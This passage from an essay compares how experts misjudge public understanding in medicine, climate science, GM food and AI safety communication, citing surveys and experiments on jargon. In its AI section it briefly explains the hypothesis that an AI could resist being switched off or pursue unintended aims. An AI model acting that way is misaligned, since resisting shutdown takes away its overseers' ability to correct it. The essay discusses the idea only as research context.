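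The same experts can also err in both directions. In *Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals’ Estimations of Health Literacy and Numeracy of Patients*, Allen, Ghoora and colleagues (2024) asked 31 patients at a London weight-loss surgery clinic to pick out real medical terms from a list that included invented ones, and to answer six numerical questions, such as working out the carbohydrates in a portion from a food label. Surgeons, nurses and dieticians then gave 36 estimates of patients' scores on each test.

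For the word test, 22 of the staff's estimates were right, 10 were too low and 4 were too high. For the number test, only 5 were right, 8 were too low and 23 were too high. The staff may have assumed that anyone who could follow a conversation about surgery could also do the arithmetic. Or they may just have guessed too close to the middle, as people do with most percentages. That could also explain the errors, since 25 of the 31 patients were in the top category for words, where a wrong guess can only be too low, and 7 scored zero for numbers, where a wrong guess can only be too high.

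Even in medicine, the measurements don't establish what causes the misjudgments. The studies in the review had no comparison group, so non-experts such as receptionists might have guessed just as badly. The results also depend on the measure used. *A cross-sectional analysis of health literacy* compared family doctors' ratings of their patients' health literacy with the patients' own ratings. The doctors gave the lower rating in 39% of cases and the higher one in 23%. They may have been too pessimistic, or their patients too confident.

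Allen and colleagues conclude that professionals probably can't identify who needs help from their own estimates alone. They recommend that staff use everyday language with every patient and ask patients to explain in their own words what they have heard. Both measures reduce the need to guess what a patient knows.

### Climate terms that sound familiar

Climate scientists face a similar problem with their vocabulary. *Public Understanding of Climate Change Terms* (Bruine de Bruin, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study of it. In interviews, 20 Americans with varied views on climate change explained eight terms from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. They also rated how easy each term was to understand, from 1 (not easy at all) to 5 (very easy). The table shows five of the terms, with a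 misreading of each and a plainer wording from the study.

| Term | Ease | One misreading | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | 2.48 | Settling an argument | "To stop climate change (from getting worse)" |
| Carbon neutral | 3.11 | Producing no emissions at all | "No net increases in carbon dioxide in the air" |
| Tipping point | 3.58 | A person's breaking point | "Point at which we can no longer undo climate change" |
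| Sustainable development | 3.63 | Putting up environmentally friendly buildings | "Environmentally friendly growth" |
| Adaptation | 4.25 | Turning a book into a film | "Make changes to survive climate change" |

Seven of the 20 interviewees couldn't say what "mitigation" meant, and only nine knew that "carbon neutral" means not adding to the carbon dioxide in the air. "Adaptation" is more worrying, because people realised that "mitigation" was hard but no one said "adaptation" confused them. Climate scientists use it to mean deliberate measures such as building flood defences, while many interviewees thought of it as something that just happens in life or in evolution.

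"Abrupt change" got the highest rating for ease, at 4.65, and 18 of the 20 participants correctly said that it meant a quick or sudden change. But Ignon's *Climate change challenge*, the university's account of the study, reports that they were surprised to learn that in climate science an abrupt change can take centuries. If a speaker had asked them whether they knew the term, they would have said they did.

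Twenty interviews can show what kinds of misreading exist, but not how common they are. No new kinds came up after the seventeenth, which suggests the list is fairly complete. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues warn against treating their counts as percentages of the public, and later work supports the warning. In *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people’s understanding* (Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues, 2025), only 3% of 285 participants, most of them university students, confused "mitigation" with mediation or negotiation.

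The study shows a mismatch between the language of the reports and the language of people who might read or hear about them. It doesn't show that climate scientists misjudged anyone, because nobody asked them how many people would understand each term. Reinsberg and colleagues write that the public presumably misunderstood the terms, so the people who chose them may already have suspected a problem. Many of the reports are also for policymakers, and a scientist could write "mitigation" for a government official while knowing that most voters wouldn't recognise it.

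Some of the difficulty comes from the English words rather than the ideas. *Public understanding of climate change terminology in Germany* (Wege, Bruine de Bruin and Kause, 2024) repeated the interviews with 24 Germans. The German for "mitigation" is *Minderung*, an ordinary word for reduction, and the Germans rated it 4.04 for ease, compared with the Americans' 2.48. Education is unlikely to explain the gap, since three-quarters of each sample had a degree. But the German version also specified what was being reduced (climate change or greenhouse gas emissions), which makes it easier to understand. Of the 24 Germans, 11 were still unfamiliar with the phrase, so the high rating is again weak evidence of what they knew.

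Plainer wording helped only modestly. Reinsberg and colleagues showed some participants sentences from IPCC reports and others the same sentences rewritten to include plainer wording, then scored everyone's definitions of the terms from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct). The average score was 0.54 for the original sentences and 0.66 for the rewritten ones. Among the individual terms, only definitions of "tipping point" and "carbon dioxide removal" clearly improved, while those of "mitigation" did not. Some of the gain may have come from participants repeating what they had just read, because the rewritten sentences contained part of the answer.

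Plainer wording can also change the meaning. One interviewee suggested replacing "tipping point" with "too late to fix anything". But a tipping point is when one part of the climate system changes irreversibly, for example when an ice sheet will keep melting. People could still prevent further warming, and a reader who thought it was too late to fix anything might stop trying. AI experts who replace "hallucination" with "lying" would make a similar mistake, because "lying" is easier to understand but implies that the chatbot means to deceive.

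Some climate scientists have tried to write more plainly. The Optimist Daily (2021) reported that the team behind the US National Climate Assessment was working to make its next edition accessible, including with a video for the general public. Its director, Allison Crimmins, said that readers shouldn't need an advanced degree to understand it.

### What officials believed about GM food

In the late 1990s, a dispute over GM crops spread across Europe, and people on every side had firm ideas about what the public thought. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) compared those ideas with what ordinary people said. The project, known as PABE, covered Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In each country, the researchers interviewed at least 20 people from biotechnology companies, government, science and campaign groups. They also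 studied these groups' documents and attended their meetings. Between September 1998 and autumn 1999, they ran 70 two-hour discussions with 55 groups of citizens.

Marris and colleagues found ten common beliefs about the public that the discussions contradicted or complicated, and called them myths. The table shows five.

| Common belief | What people said in the discussions |
|---|---|
| Opposition comes from ignorance of science | They knew little genetics, but worried mainly about how companies and regulators behave |
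| People are either for or against GM organisms | They saw good and bad sides, and judged different uses separately |
| People want labels so they can choose what they eat | They also wanted to boycott producers and make unexpected harm easier to trace |
| People demand zero risk | They took risk for granted, and objected when officials denied being uncertain |
| "Mad cow disease" destroyed trust in regulators | They thought the scandal showed how regulators normally behave |

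The other five beliefs were that people accept GM medicines but not GM food because only medicines benefit them personally, that Europeans are being selfish towards poor countries, that people wrongly think only GM food is unnatural, that their objections are ethical and have nothing to do with risk, and that the media manipulate them.

Officials and companies were often right about what people thought but wrong about why. People did want labels, for example, and did view GM medicines more favourably than GM food, so a survey that asked officials to guess those opinions might have found them well informed. But an official who thinks that people like GM medicines only because they might need one could expect them to welcome a GM food with extra vitamins. People in the discussions also gave reasons that extra vitamins wouldn't address: medicines were better tested, doctors gave them to particular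 patients who needed them, and shops were already full of food.

The discussions also showed knowledge that experts had overlooked. People who couldn't explain genetic modification knew that bees fly from field to field and that pests become resistant to whatever farmers use against them. They asked whether a crop that killed one insect would kill others too, even in countries where the press had not yet covered the question. Marris and colleagues note that early official risk assessments left out some of these possible harms, and that experts examined them only after the controversy began.

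PABE didn't count how many officials held each belief, and Marris and colleagues admit that they oversimplified what officials thought by concentrating on the beliefs their discussions contradicted. Brian Wynne, one of the lead researchers, had already criticised this view of the public, so the team may have been quick to see it in the interviews. But the team was willing to report a result it hadn't expected, which was that the arguments were very similar in all five countries.

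### The tomato question

The Eurobarometer, a survey for the European Commission, asked people whether this statement was true or false: "Ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified tomatoes do." It is false, because all tomatoes contain genes. Gaskell reports in *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* that the 1999 survey questioned 16,082 people across the European Union. In that survey, 35% answered correctly, 35% answered wrongly and 30% said they didn't know.

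Marris and colleagues often heard officials and scientists say that 70% of the public believed ordinary tomatoes had no genes. In the survey behind that claim, only 35% gave the wrong answer, and including everyone who didn't know raises the figure to just 65%. This is one of the few cases where we can check a common claim about public knowledge against its source, and the claim made the public look much less informed than it was.

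Lucky guesses make the result harder to interpret. Let k be the share who knew the answer, m the share who firmly believed the wrong one, and g the share who guessed at random. Then

k + g/2 = 35% and m + g/2 = 35%,

so k and m must be equal. At one extreme, 35% knew the answer and 35% had a false belief. At the other, 70% tossed a mental coin and nobody knew or believed anything. The truth could be anywhere between.

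The PABE discussions suggest that guessing was common. In nearly every session, someone asked how GM plants differed from grafted or ordinarily bred ones, and the group usually admitted that it didn't know. Most Europeans didn't know whether ordinary tomatoes had genes, but officials mistook this lack of knowledge for a firm false belief, which they then used to explain why people opposed GM food.

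Marris and colleagues think such mistakes persisted because officials learned about the public from opinion polls, the press and campaigners. Polls with fixed answers made people look more decided than they were, and officials often ignored the "don't knows". At work, officials usually met no members of the public except activists, who tend to take extreme positions in negotiations. This is social sampling again, but with unusual outsiders instead of colleagues. An AI executive whose only critics are protesters outside the office could misjudge the public in the same way.

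*EU study uncovers myths about public attitudes to biotechnology*, a news item from CORDIS, the European Commission's own research service, called common ideas about the public "mere myths". Marris and colleagues wanted institutions to go further by admitting past errors, explaining what they didn't know and punishing mismanagement, instead of improving their publicity. But in 2024 the London survey of AI researchers again found the belief that ignorance causes opposition.

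### Does ignorance explain opposition?

That belief is the deficit model again. PABE supports the model's premise that people know little about the science, but not its conclusion that teaching them would win them over. Even if everyone in Europe had known that all tomatoes contain genes, people would still have wanted to know who profited from GM crops and who would pay if something went wrong.

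Survey evidence on GM food supports the same conclusion. Marris and colleagues cite analyses of the Eurobarometer that found no linear relationship between how much people knew and how they felt about GM organisms, and other studies in which people who knew more were more sceptical or more divided. If learning about a technology makes some people keener and others more hostile, the two effects can cancel out in the average, even though knowledge affects attitudes in both groups.

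Defenders of the deficit model can reply that knowledge does seem to matter for climate change. Reinsberg and colleagues cite a study from 2000 which found that knowing the causes of climate change was the strongest predictor of whether people intended to act on it and vote for policies to address it. *Should we change the term we use for “climate change”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra) found in a national experiment that Americans were generally less concerned, and less supportive of climate policies, when they didn't know the term in the question. Neither result proves that knowledge changes minds, since people who already worry about the climate probably read more about it.

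The two cases may differ because the facts are more relevant to people's concerns in one than in the other. Learning that burning coal warms the planet gives someone a reason to support burning less of it, but a person who distrusts seed companies has no reason to trust them after learning that ordinary tomatoes contain genes.

Reinsberg and colleagues also tested whether clearer wording made people more willing to act. It improved their understanding, but their average intention to behave sustainably rose only from 5.18 to 5.33 on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. This is weak evidence against the deficit model, because the study was too small to rule out a modest effect and learning what "carbon dioxide removal" means gives people little reason to behave more sustainably.

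Some researchers would stop trying to teach the public and work with people's first impressions instead. *Genomics?*, a paper on how people interpret the names of technologies, points out that nobody has time to study every new thing, so people must judge on little information. It suggests that experts should choose names that lead people to suitable conclusions, such as "global warming" instead of "climate change", because people connect warming more readily with melting ice and human activity. That may work when people share the expert's aims. But the PABE groups reacted badly when they felt someone was managing them. Many participants liked the idea of using GM crops against hunger, yet saw companies' promises to feed the world as a marketing trick.

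Officials in the PABE study also told each other that the public had always resisted new technologies, such as trains and cars, and had always got used to them. On this view, officials have little need to find out what worries people, because the worry will pass. Marris and colleagues reply that people accepted cars only after governments had regulated how companies built them and people drove them. Some early fears also came true, since cars do kill pedestrians.

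### Where AI differs

In all three cases, people's silence or confidence could mislead an expert. Patients hid their confusion, interviewees called "adaptation" easy, and survey respondents guessed about tomatoes. AI users can hide their confusion too, but many have direct experience of the technology, which GM shoppers lacked. Nobody could taste whether soya was genetically modified, and the first GM ingredients in Europe often had no label. By contrast, about half of American adults use chatbots, and many people have seen AI get things wrong.

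An expert on AI is therefore more likely than an expert on GM crops to underestimate what people have learned for themselves. This applies mainly to AI that people can see. When a government uses AI to help decide who gets welfare benefits, an applicant may never know, much as a shopper in 1998 didn't know about the soya. People judging that kind of AI have to rely on how the institutions behind it have behaved before, as the PABE groups did.

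AI also changes much faster. The Eurobarometer's question about whether ordinary tomatoes contain genes has the same right answer now as in 1999. Reinsberg and colleagues could test the same eight climate terms four years after the original interviews. But by 2025, when pollsters asked the Searchlight question about how chatbots answer, web search had already complicated it.

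## How have AI safety researchers judged what outsiders would understand?

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, have argued since at least 2007 about what outsiders would understand, whereas the officials in the GM dispute mostly shared one view of the public. Some researchers have warned their colleagues that they explain far too little. Others thought most people would dismiss or distort the message however well anyone explained it, and for years they concentrated on persuading technical people instead.

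### How many steps away is the listener?

In everyday conversation, we rarely have to explain more than one new thing at a time. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, imagines a hunter-gatherer who finds an oasis and has to tell the others where it is, but not what an oasis is or why water is worth having. But a scientist may have to explain several unfamiliar ideas before an audience can follow the main point. *Inferential Distance*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, the forum that formed around Yudkowsky's essays, defines this distance as the number of steps or concepts two people need to share before one can follow the other's point.

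Yudkowsky thinks people expect this distance to be short because it nearly always was when humans lived in small bands. His example is a biologist who defends evolution by saying it's the simplest explanation. A physicist, who has learned how often simple theories have succeeded since Newton, finds this persuasive. Someone without that background finds it mildly interesting but can't see why the biologist is so sure. The biologist decides that this listener is stupid, and comes across to them as arrogant.

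Explanations of AI risk can fail in the same way. Suppose a researcher wants to explain why an AI system might stop people from switching it off. Developers train a model on examples instead of writing its rules, so it could end up with aims that nobody intended. Whatever those aims are, it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps running. Safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

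A third of adults in the Searchlight poll thought that programmers write down rules for AI. They would reasonably wonder why the programmers don't just add a rule against resisting shutdown, and a researcher who starts with subgoals has skipped the step needed to answer them.

Small errors about each step can also add up. If a share p of the audience can follow each step, and following one step doesn't make people any more likely to follow the next, then

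share who follow all n steps = pⁿ.

Suppose 80% of listeners can follow each step, but the speaker thinks 90% can. That 10-point error is at the upper end of what the curse-of-knowledge experiments found. After five steps, the speaker expects to have kept 59% of the audience but has kept 33%, an error of 26 points. In practice, a listener who follows one step is probably more likely to follow the next, so the error would grow more slowly.

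Yudkowsky did not test his claim about hunter-gatherers, and his evidence for the rest was his own experience of failed explanations. But the experiments described earlier support his main prediction, that speakers, for whatever reason, overestimate what their listeners know.

### Aiming too high

Two days later, in *Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!*, Yudkowsky gave an example of his own. He had written an introduction to Bayesian reasoning (a way of revising probabilities as evidence comes in) for elementary school children, but the people who wrote to thank him were undergraduates, journalists and professors from other fields. On rereading it, he noticed that it never explained what a probability was. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle had told him a similar story about a paper meant for academics in other fields, or even reporters, which became one of Merkle's most popular papers among specialists.

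When a commenter doubted that children could have coped with the opening problem, about breast cancer screening, Yudkowsky replied that he had started from his own ability at that age and had not allowed nearly enough for other children being worse at mathematics. He was describing anchoring and adjustment in his own reasoning.

Both stories may exaggerate how badly the writers misjudged their readers. Children rarely send fan mail about statistics, so Yudkowsky's letters would have come mostly from adults even if some children had understood him. Merkle's measure was citations, which come from people who write papers, so it would have missed a reporter who understood every word.

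### Why many researchers avoided the public

Yudkowsky's argument seems to imply that explanations should be longer and start with more basic ideas, but his colleagues also used it as a reason not to address the general public. In 2000 he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on making smarter-than-human AI safe. Around 2013, in a forum thread called *MIRI strategy*, a reader asked why MIRI had never produced a plain-language pamphlet or video about the danger. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, replied that pamphlets work for charities that dig wells in Africa but not for MIRI, because "the inferential distance is too great".

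Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet, which "accomplished nothing". Yudkowsky had also spent several early years appealing directly to people interested in future technology, but most responded to his arguments more or less at random. So he wrote a long series of essays on clear thinking, and a Harry Potter novel on the same theme, to attract people who might reason better. By the time of the thread, MIRI was distributing the novel at leading universities and technology companies.

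The reader, unconvinced, asked what evidence MIRI had that people without technical training couldn't follow the argument. The reader had come to take the risk seriously after about 20 minutes of conversation and had since persuaded others in under an hour. Muehlhauser estimated in reply that a charity might need 1,000 pamphlets about wells to find five people who would do something useful, while MIRI would need 100,000.

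That estimate was about recruitment. A pamphlet could teach 50,000 people why some researchers fear advanced AI and still lead only five of them to change careers or donate. MIRI may have been right that pamphlets were a poor way to find recruits, but low recruitment doesn't show that readers failed to understand the argument.

Other people worried about reputation. Some in the *MIRI strategy* thread pointed to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions were famous but who they thought had lost credibility with many people. One feared that recruiting environmental campaigners would make concern about AI look like hostility to technology. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, another post from the same community, argues that when an audience doesn't find a speaker credible, it becomes less willing to think about the risk at all, even if everything the speaker says is true.

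In 2016, Holden Karnofsky gave a different reason for caution in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His organisation, the Open Philanthropy Project, was about to make AI risk a grant priority. He feared that publicity would lead to crude or inaccurate media stories, which could bring premature regulation and turn AI researchers against anyone who discussed the risks. He thought this had already begun. Open Philanthropy therefore planned to build close ties with leading AI researchers and to fund technical work and careful policy analysis.

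Karnofsky feared what journalists and politicians would do with the message, so his fear could be justified even if the public understood the argument. He also admitted that he might be in an "echo chamber" of like-minded advisers. When his team sought out AI researchers who might disagree, 25 of the 35 they approached agreed to talk, and fewer were strong sceptics than the team had expected. But several prominent researchers whom the team suspected of being sceptics refused, so strong sceptics may be more common than the conversations suggested.

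### Grace's challenge

By 2022, many people who feared advanced AI still dismissed trying to slow it down, partly because they thought they would never persuade enough people. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disagreed in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She described a common assumption that only an intellectual elite could appreciate the argument. People who held it reasoned that if professors on Twitter were so hard to convince, ordinary people must be impossible to convince.

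Grace's experience was the opposite. She couldn't remember having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, and some were already worried. A makeup artist in a shop gave her a long speech about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago agreed with her enthusiastically. She guessed that the people hardest to persuade were intellectuals close to the AI safety community, who had more status at stake in the argument. If so, her colleagues had judged the public by an unrepresentative group, much as officials had judged the European public by the activists they met.

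Grace also thought that most people had never heard the arguments. She suspected that many assumed somebody had programmed modern AI systems, as the Searchlight poll later confirmed, and that they might worry more if they learned that even the developers don't understand how the systems work inside. She believed this could be explained in a minute, whereas Muehlhauser had thought the gap in understanding was too large to close.

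Grace's evidence was no better than MIRI's. Drivers have good reason to agree with their passengers, and people who talk at length about AI to customers are probably more interested in it than most. Some of the strangers she spoke to may also have hidden their confusion, as the doctors' patients did. Grace called her guess about sceptics weak and said it might not hold in cultures further from her own.

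Grace also argued that people only need to dislike a technology to slow it down, whether or not they understand it. Public opposition has held back genetic engineering, although few opponents could explain how it works, and clumsy regulations unintentionally delay things every day. This answers the objection that a confused public would be useless, but only if the goal is to slow AI in general. Karnofsky wanted AI's benefits and feared badly aimed rules, so he worried about an angry public with the wrong idea of the danger.

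### What happened in 2023

Events the following year tested both views. An open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky wrote an article for *TIME* demanding a worldwide halt to the largest training runs, and the article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week.

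*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than MIRI expected, and that their responses were "pretty reasonable". MIRI, which had mostly spoken to technical audiences, made policy and public communication higher priorities than research. *Communications in Hard Mode*, a post by a new employee, explains that MIRI also adopted a blunt style, avoiding euphemisms and unnecessary academic language even when this makes it seem less respectable. Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, disagreed with the change. In a footnote to the strategy update, she argued that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

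MIRI's admission is a rare case of AI experts reporting that they underestimated the public. But MIRI hadn't recorded a numerical prediction, so nobody can say how large the error was. The public had also changed, which MIRI credits partly to the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Muehlhauser could have been right about the pamphlet's readers in 2013, who had to imagine a machine that could hold a conversation, but wrong about readers in 2023, who might already have used one.

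The May statement also avoided the problem of inferential distance, because it contained only a conclusion and a list of signatures, with no argument to follow. Readers could take it seriously because they trusted the signatories, without knowing what any of them thought would go wrong. MIRI thought the public warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, were pivotal. That fits the earlier claim that audiences respond to a speaker's credibility, but it gives little indication of how many people could follow the reasoning.

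Polls are consistent with both views. Pew's 2024 survey showed that worry about AI extended well beyond an elite, but people can worry about jobs or fraud without thinking about extinction. In a poll cited by Noah Wilson on the Effective Altruism Forum, 67% of people thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than humans, but 72% worried about its risks only a little or not at all. At least 39% therefore gave both answers.

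Wilson infers that people don't appreciate what smarter-than-human AI would mean. That may be true of some people, but others may have thought about it and decided that the companies will keep control, or that it won't happen for a century. Treating their answer as ignorance would repeat the mistake of the deficit model. In Wilson's pilot study, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute article about superintelligence. This supports Grace's view that a short explanation can have an effect, although the concern people feel just after reading a warning may not last.

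### Terms that other AI researchers don't know

While safety researchers debated whether the public could understand them, much of their vocabulary hadn't reached the rest of their own field. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, and roughly one in ten worked on AI safety. Respondents rated how well they knew several terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

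| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same subgoals | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

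Field's abstract understates how familiar the experts were with instrumental convergence by mistakenly stating that only 21% "had heard of" it. In the full results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, another 16% knew it a little, and the remaining 63% had at most heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the true figure is higher because some of the 63% had heard of it too.

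Even by the correct figures, most of the audience at a machine learning conference would not understand a safety researcher who used the term without defining it. Among the academics, 70% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Familiarity across the whole field may be even lower, since only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

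This kind of ignorance extends beyond safety. In the same survey, 43% of the experts were equally unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a basic idea in machine learning theory, and the safety researchers tended to know technical machine learning terms less well than their colleagues did. AI is now such a large field that specialists are often outsiders to one another's areas. As in the study of climate terms, nobody asked the specialists to guess how many outsiders would know each term.

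Many of the experts seem to have accepted the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Its best-known example is that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. While 51% agreed with this, only 37% knew the term even a little. If the two figures describe the same people, at least 14% agreed but barely knew the term or didn't know it at all. Some American adults similarly accepted the idea behind "hallucination" without knowing the word.

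Field found that experts who knew the safety terms were more worried about AI, and suggested that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 people knew the term that well, and some of them were presumably safety researchers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it.

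In a small test of whether reading changes minds, the survey's experts rated the same statements before and after reading one of four passages, three of which warned about AI or other powerful technologies. Their opinions barely moved, and Field couldn't show that any passage had an effect. Wilson's readers had responded much more strongly to a three-minute article. This difference fits Grace's guess about stubborn insiders, but the two studies used different texts and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

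### A warning with 142 million views

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The Axios column *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that his warning had 142 million views on X in about a day and a half. The researcher who leads Anthropic's alignment work publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10%. Members of Congress from both parties responded within a day.

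VandeHei and Allen point out that many people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given similar warnings for years. If the public had ignored those warnings because it couldn't understand them, it should also have ignored a junior employee who repeated them. So the earlier lack of response was poor evidence that the argument was too hard to understand. VandeHei and Allen credit the post's tone and timing. The resignation may also have helped, since anyone can see that a person who gives up a job over a danger probably believes the danger is real.

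The 142 million views are equally poor evidence that people understood. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several. Traffic to Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* is a weak measure of how well the public received his argument for the same reason. VandeHei and Allen also write that most people still find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine. Someone who thinks of AI that way would have to completely rethink what it is before they could see how it might kill anyone.

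Press attention can give researchers a short time to explain their arguments. *Keep Chasing AI Safety Press Coverage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that even the biggest news stories last a median of seven days, and urges advocates to seek interviews constantly. A week is long enough to spread a conclusion, but it may be too short for an explanation with five unfamiliar steps, especially if each interview has to start from the first.

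To find out what people took from Coxon's warning, a pollster would have to ask them to explain in their own words how AI might cause a catastrophe. Suppose one viewer thinks programmers write an AI's rules, and concludes that a malicious programmer might tell it to attack people. That viewer would count as worried in any poll, and Grace could reasonably expect them to support slowing AI down. But they might be satisfied by background checks on programmers, which would do nothing to stop an AI from acquiring aims that nobody gave it, the danger safety researchers have in mind.

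## What does a wrong estimate do to an explanation?

An expert who overestimates what an audience knows will probably explain too little, and one who underestimates it will probably explain too much. Whether this harms the audience is less clear, because listeners can ask about what they didn't follow and readers can skip what they already know. To find out, researchers have to change what experts believe about their listeners while keeping the listeners the same.

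In *Is underestimation less detrimental than overestimation?*, Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2007) did this with 45 pairs of students in Germany. In each pair, a computer science student played the expert and a psychology or humanities student the layperson. The researchers chose only laypeople with middling scores on a test of computer and internet knowledge. Each layperson sent the expert six prepared questions, such as what an FTP server is, or why the printer prints only one part of a web page. The expert typed answers from another room, and the layperson could reply with further questions.

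Each expert's screen showed ratings of the layperson's knowledge on two six-point scales. A third of the experts saw the true ratings. For another third, the researchers had raised both ratings by two points, and for the rest they had lowered them by two. The laypeople didn't know that the experts could see ratings. Before and after the session, the laypeople wrote answers to the six questions, which the researchers marked out of 18. They knew almost nothing at first, scoring about 1.

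| Average per pair | True rating | Rating too high | Rating too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's basic statements | 34.5 | 27.7 | 47.5 |
| Expert's advanced statements | 23.9 | 32.6 | 11.7 |
| Layperson's gain in marks | 8.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Layperson's questions about the expert's wording | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Layperson's requests for more information | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The experts used the ratings. Their answers were about 110 words long in every group, but experts who saw inflated ratings wrote more advanced statements and used nearly twice as many technical terms as those who saw deflated ones. The laypeople learned about a quarter less when the rating was wrong in either direction.

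Wrong ratings also led to more questions. Laypeople whose experts overestimated them mostly asked what the experts' words meant. Those whose experts underestimated them mostly asked for more information, although the increase in such requests wasn't quite statistically significant. The extra questions didn't make up for the worse explanations, perhaps because there were so few of them. The experts don't seem to have learned from the questions, since their last answers were as technical as their first. Someone who writes an article or gives a television interview gets no questions from the audience, so a wrong estimate could do more damage there.

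### When simple is too simple

The result counts against the common advice to assume that the listener knows nothing, and against treating Yudkowsky's "Aim low!" as a rule for every audience. Wittwer and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers who already knew a fair amount learned more from a harder text than an easier one. The harder text probably made them think about how its ideas fitted together, while the easier one mostly repeated what they knew.

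But the researchers had deliberately left out complete beginners, who might have learned most from the simplest answers. Each group also had only 15 pairs, and the main test compared the true-rating group with the other two combined. In separate comparisons, neither kind of error reduced learning by a statistically significant amount, though both came close. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that wrong estimates do harm, but it can't show which kind does more harm.

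It also doesn't show how often experts make these errors on their own, because the researchers supplied the wrong estimates. Other studies that Wittwer and colleagues cite suggest that experts make both. In one, experts explained a task to beginners in more advanced and less concrete terms than less experienced people did, and the beginners had more trouble following the experts. In another, computer support advisers often repeated things that the user had already understood. When most laypeople knew a term, computer experts in a third study clearly underestimated how many did.

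### Jargon and its definitions

An expert who overestimates what an audience knows is likely to leave jargon undefined. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) gave 650 American adults three short paragraphs, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half read versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph, and the rest read versions with plain words instead. On a seven-point scale for ease of reading, readers rated the jargon versions 4.57 and the plain versions 5.27.

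People who found the text harder to read also resisted its message more, for example by thinking up counterarguments. Those who resisted more saw the technologies as riskier and supported them less. But through this resistance, jargon raised perceived risk by only about 0.11 points and lowered support by 0.08 on seven-point scales. Bullock and colleagues accept that they can't be sure harder reading caused the resistance. Someone who already dislikes self-driving cars may find any paragraph about them hard to read.

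Half of those who read the jargon could see a definition by moving the mouse over an underlined term, but they found the text no easier than the other half did. This doesn't show that definitions are useless. They may have helped people understand the text, but Bullock and colleagues didn't test comprehension. Some readers may never have moved the mouse. The experiment also didn't try putting the definition in the sentence, as in "chatbots sometimes make things up, which researchers call hallucinating".

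The same 650 people answered questions about themselves. Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020) reports that those who had read the jargon were less interested in science, felt less informed about it and thought they were worse at it, whether or not the terms were defined. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* argues that jargon makes people identify less with the science community, which in turn makes them less interested. Both papers used the same participants, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

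Hillary Shulman, who led the second analysis, found an exception. *Don't dumb it down* (Shulman and Bullock, 2020) reports a study from the first weeks of the pandemic in which 393 Americans received a message about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy. Jargon lowered ratings for ease by 0.74 points for the policy message and 0.47 for the flood message, but had no detectable effect on the COVID-19 message. Shulman and Bullock think people were willing to make an effort because the subject was urgent. Someone who fears losing their job to AI might likewise work through an article full of unfamiliar terms that a mildly curious reader would abandon.

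In this experiment, people who saw jargon rated a message 0.35 points more credible than people who found it equally easy to read but saw no jargon. Jargon also made the policy message harder to read, which lowered its credibility by 0.22 points, so jargon may have made that message slightly more credible overall.

Plain wording can also teach people something false. The plain version of the jargon paragraph about surgical robots replaced "AI integration" with "programming" that made the robot's movements more precise. A third of the adults in the Searchlight poll already thought programmers write down rules for how AI should write. An article about chatbots that made the same substitution would be easier to read, but it would confirm their mistake.

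### Satisfied but no wiser

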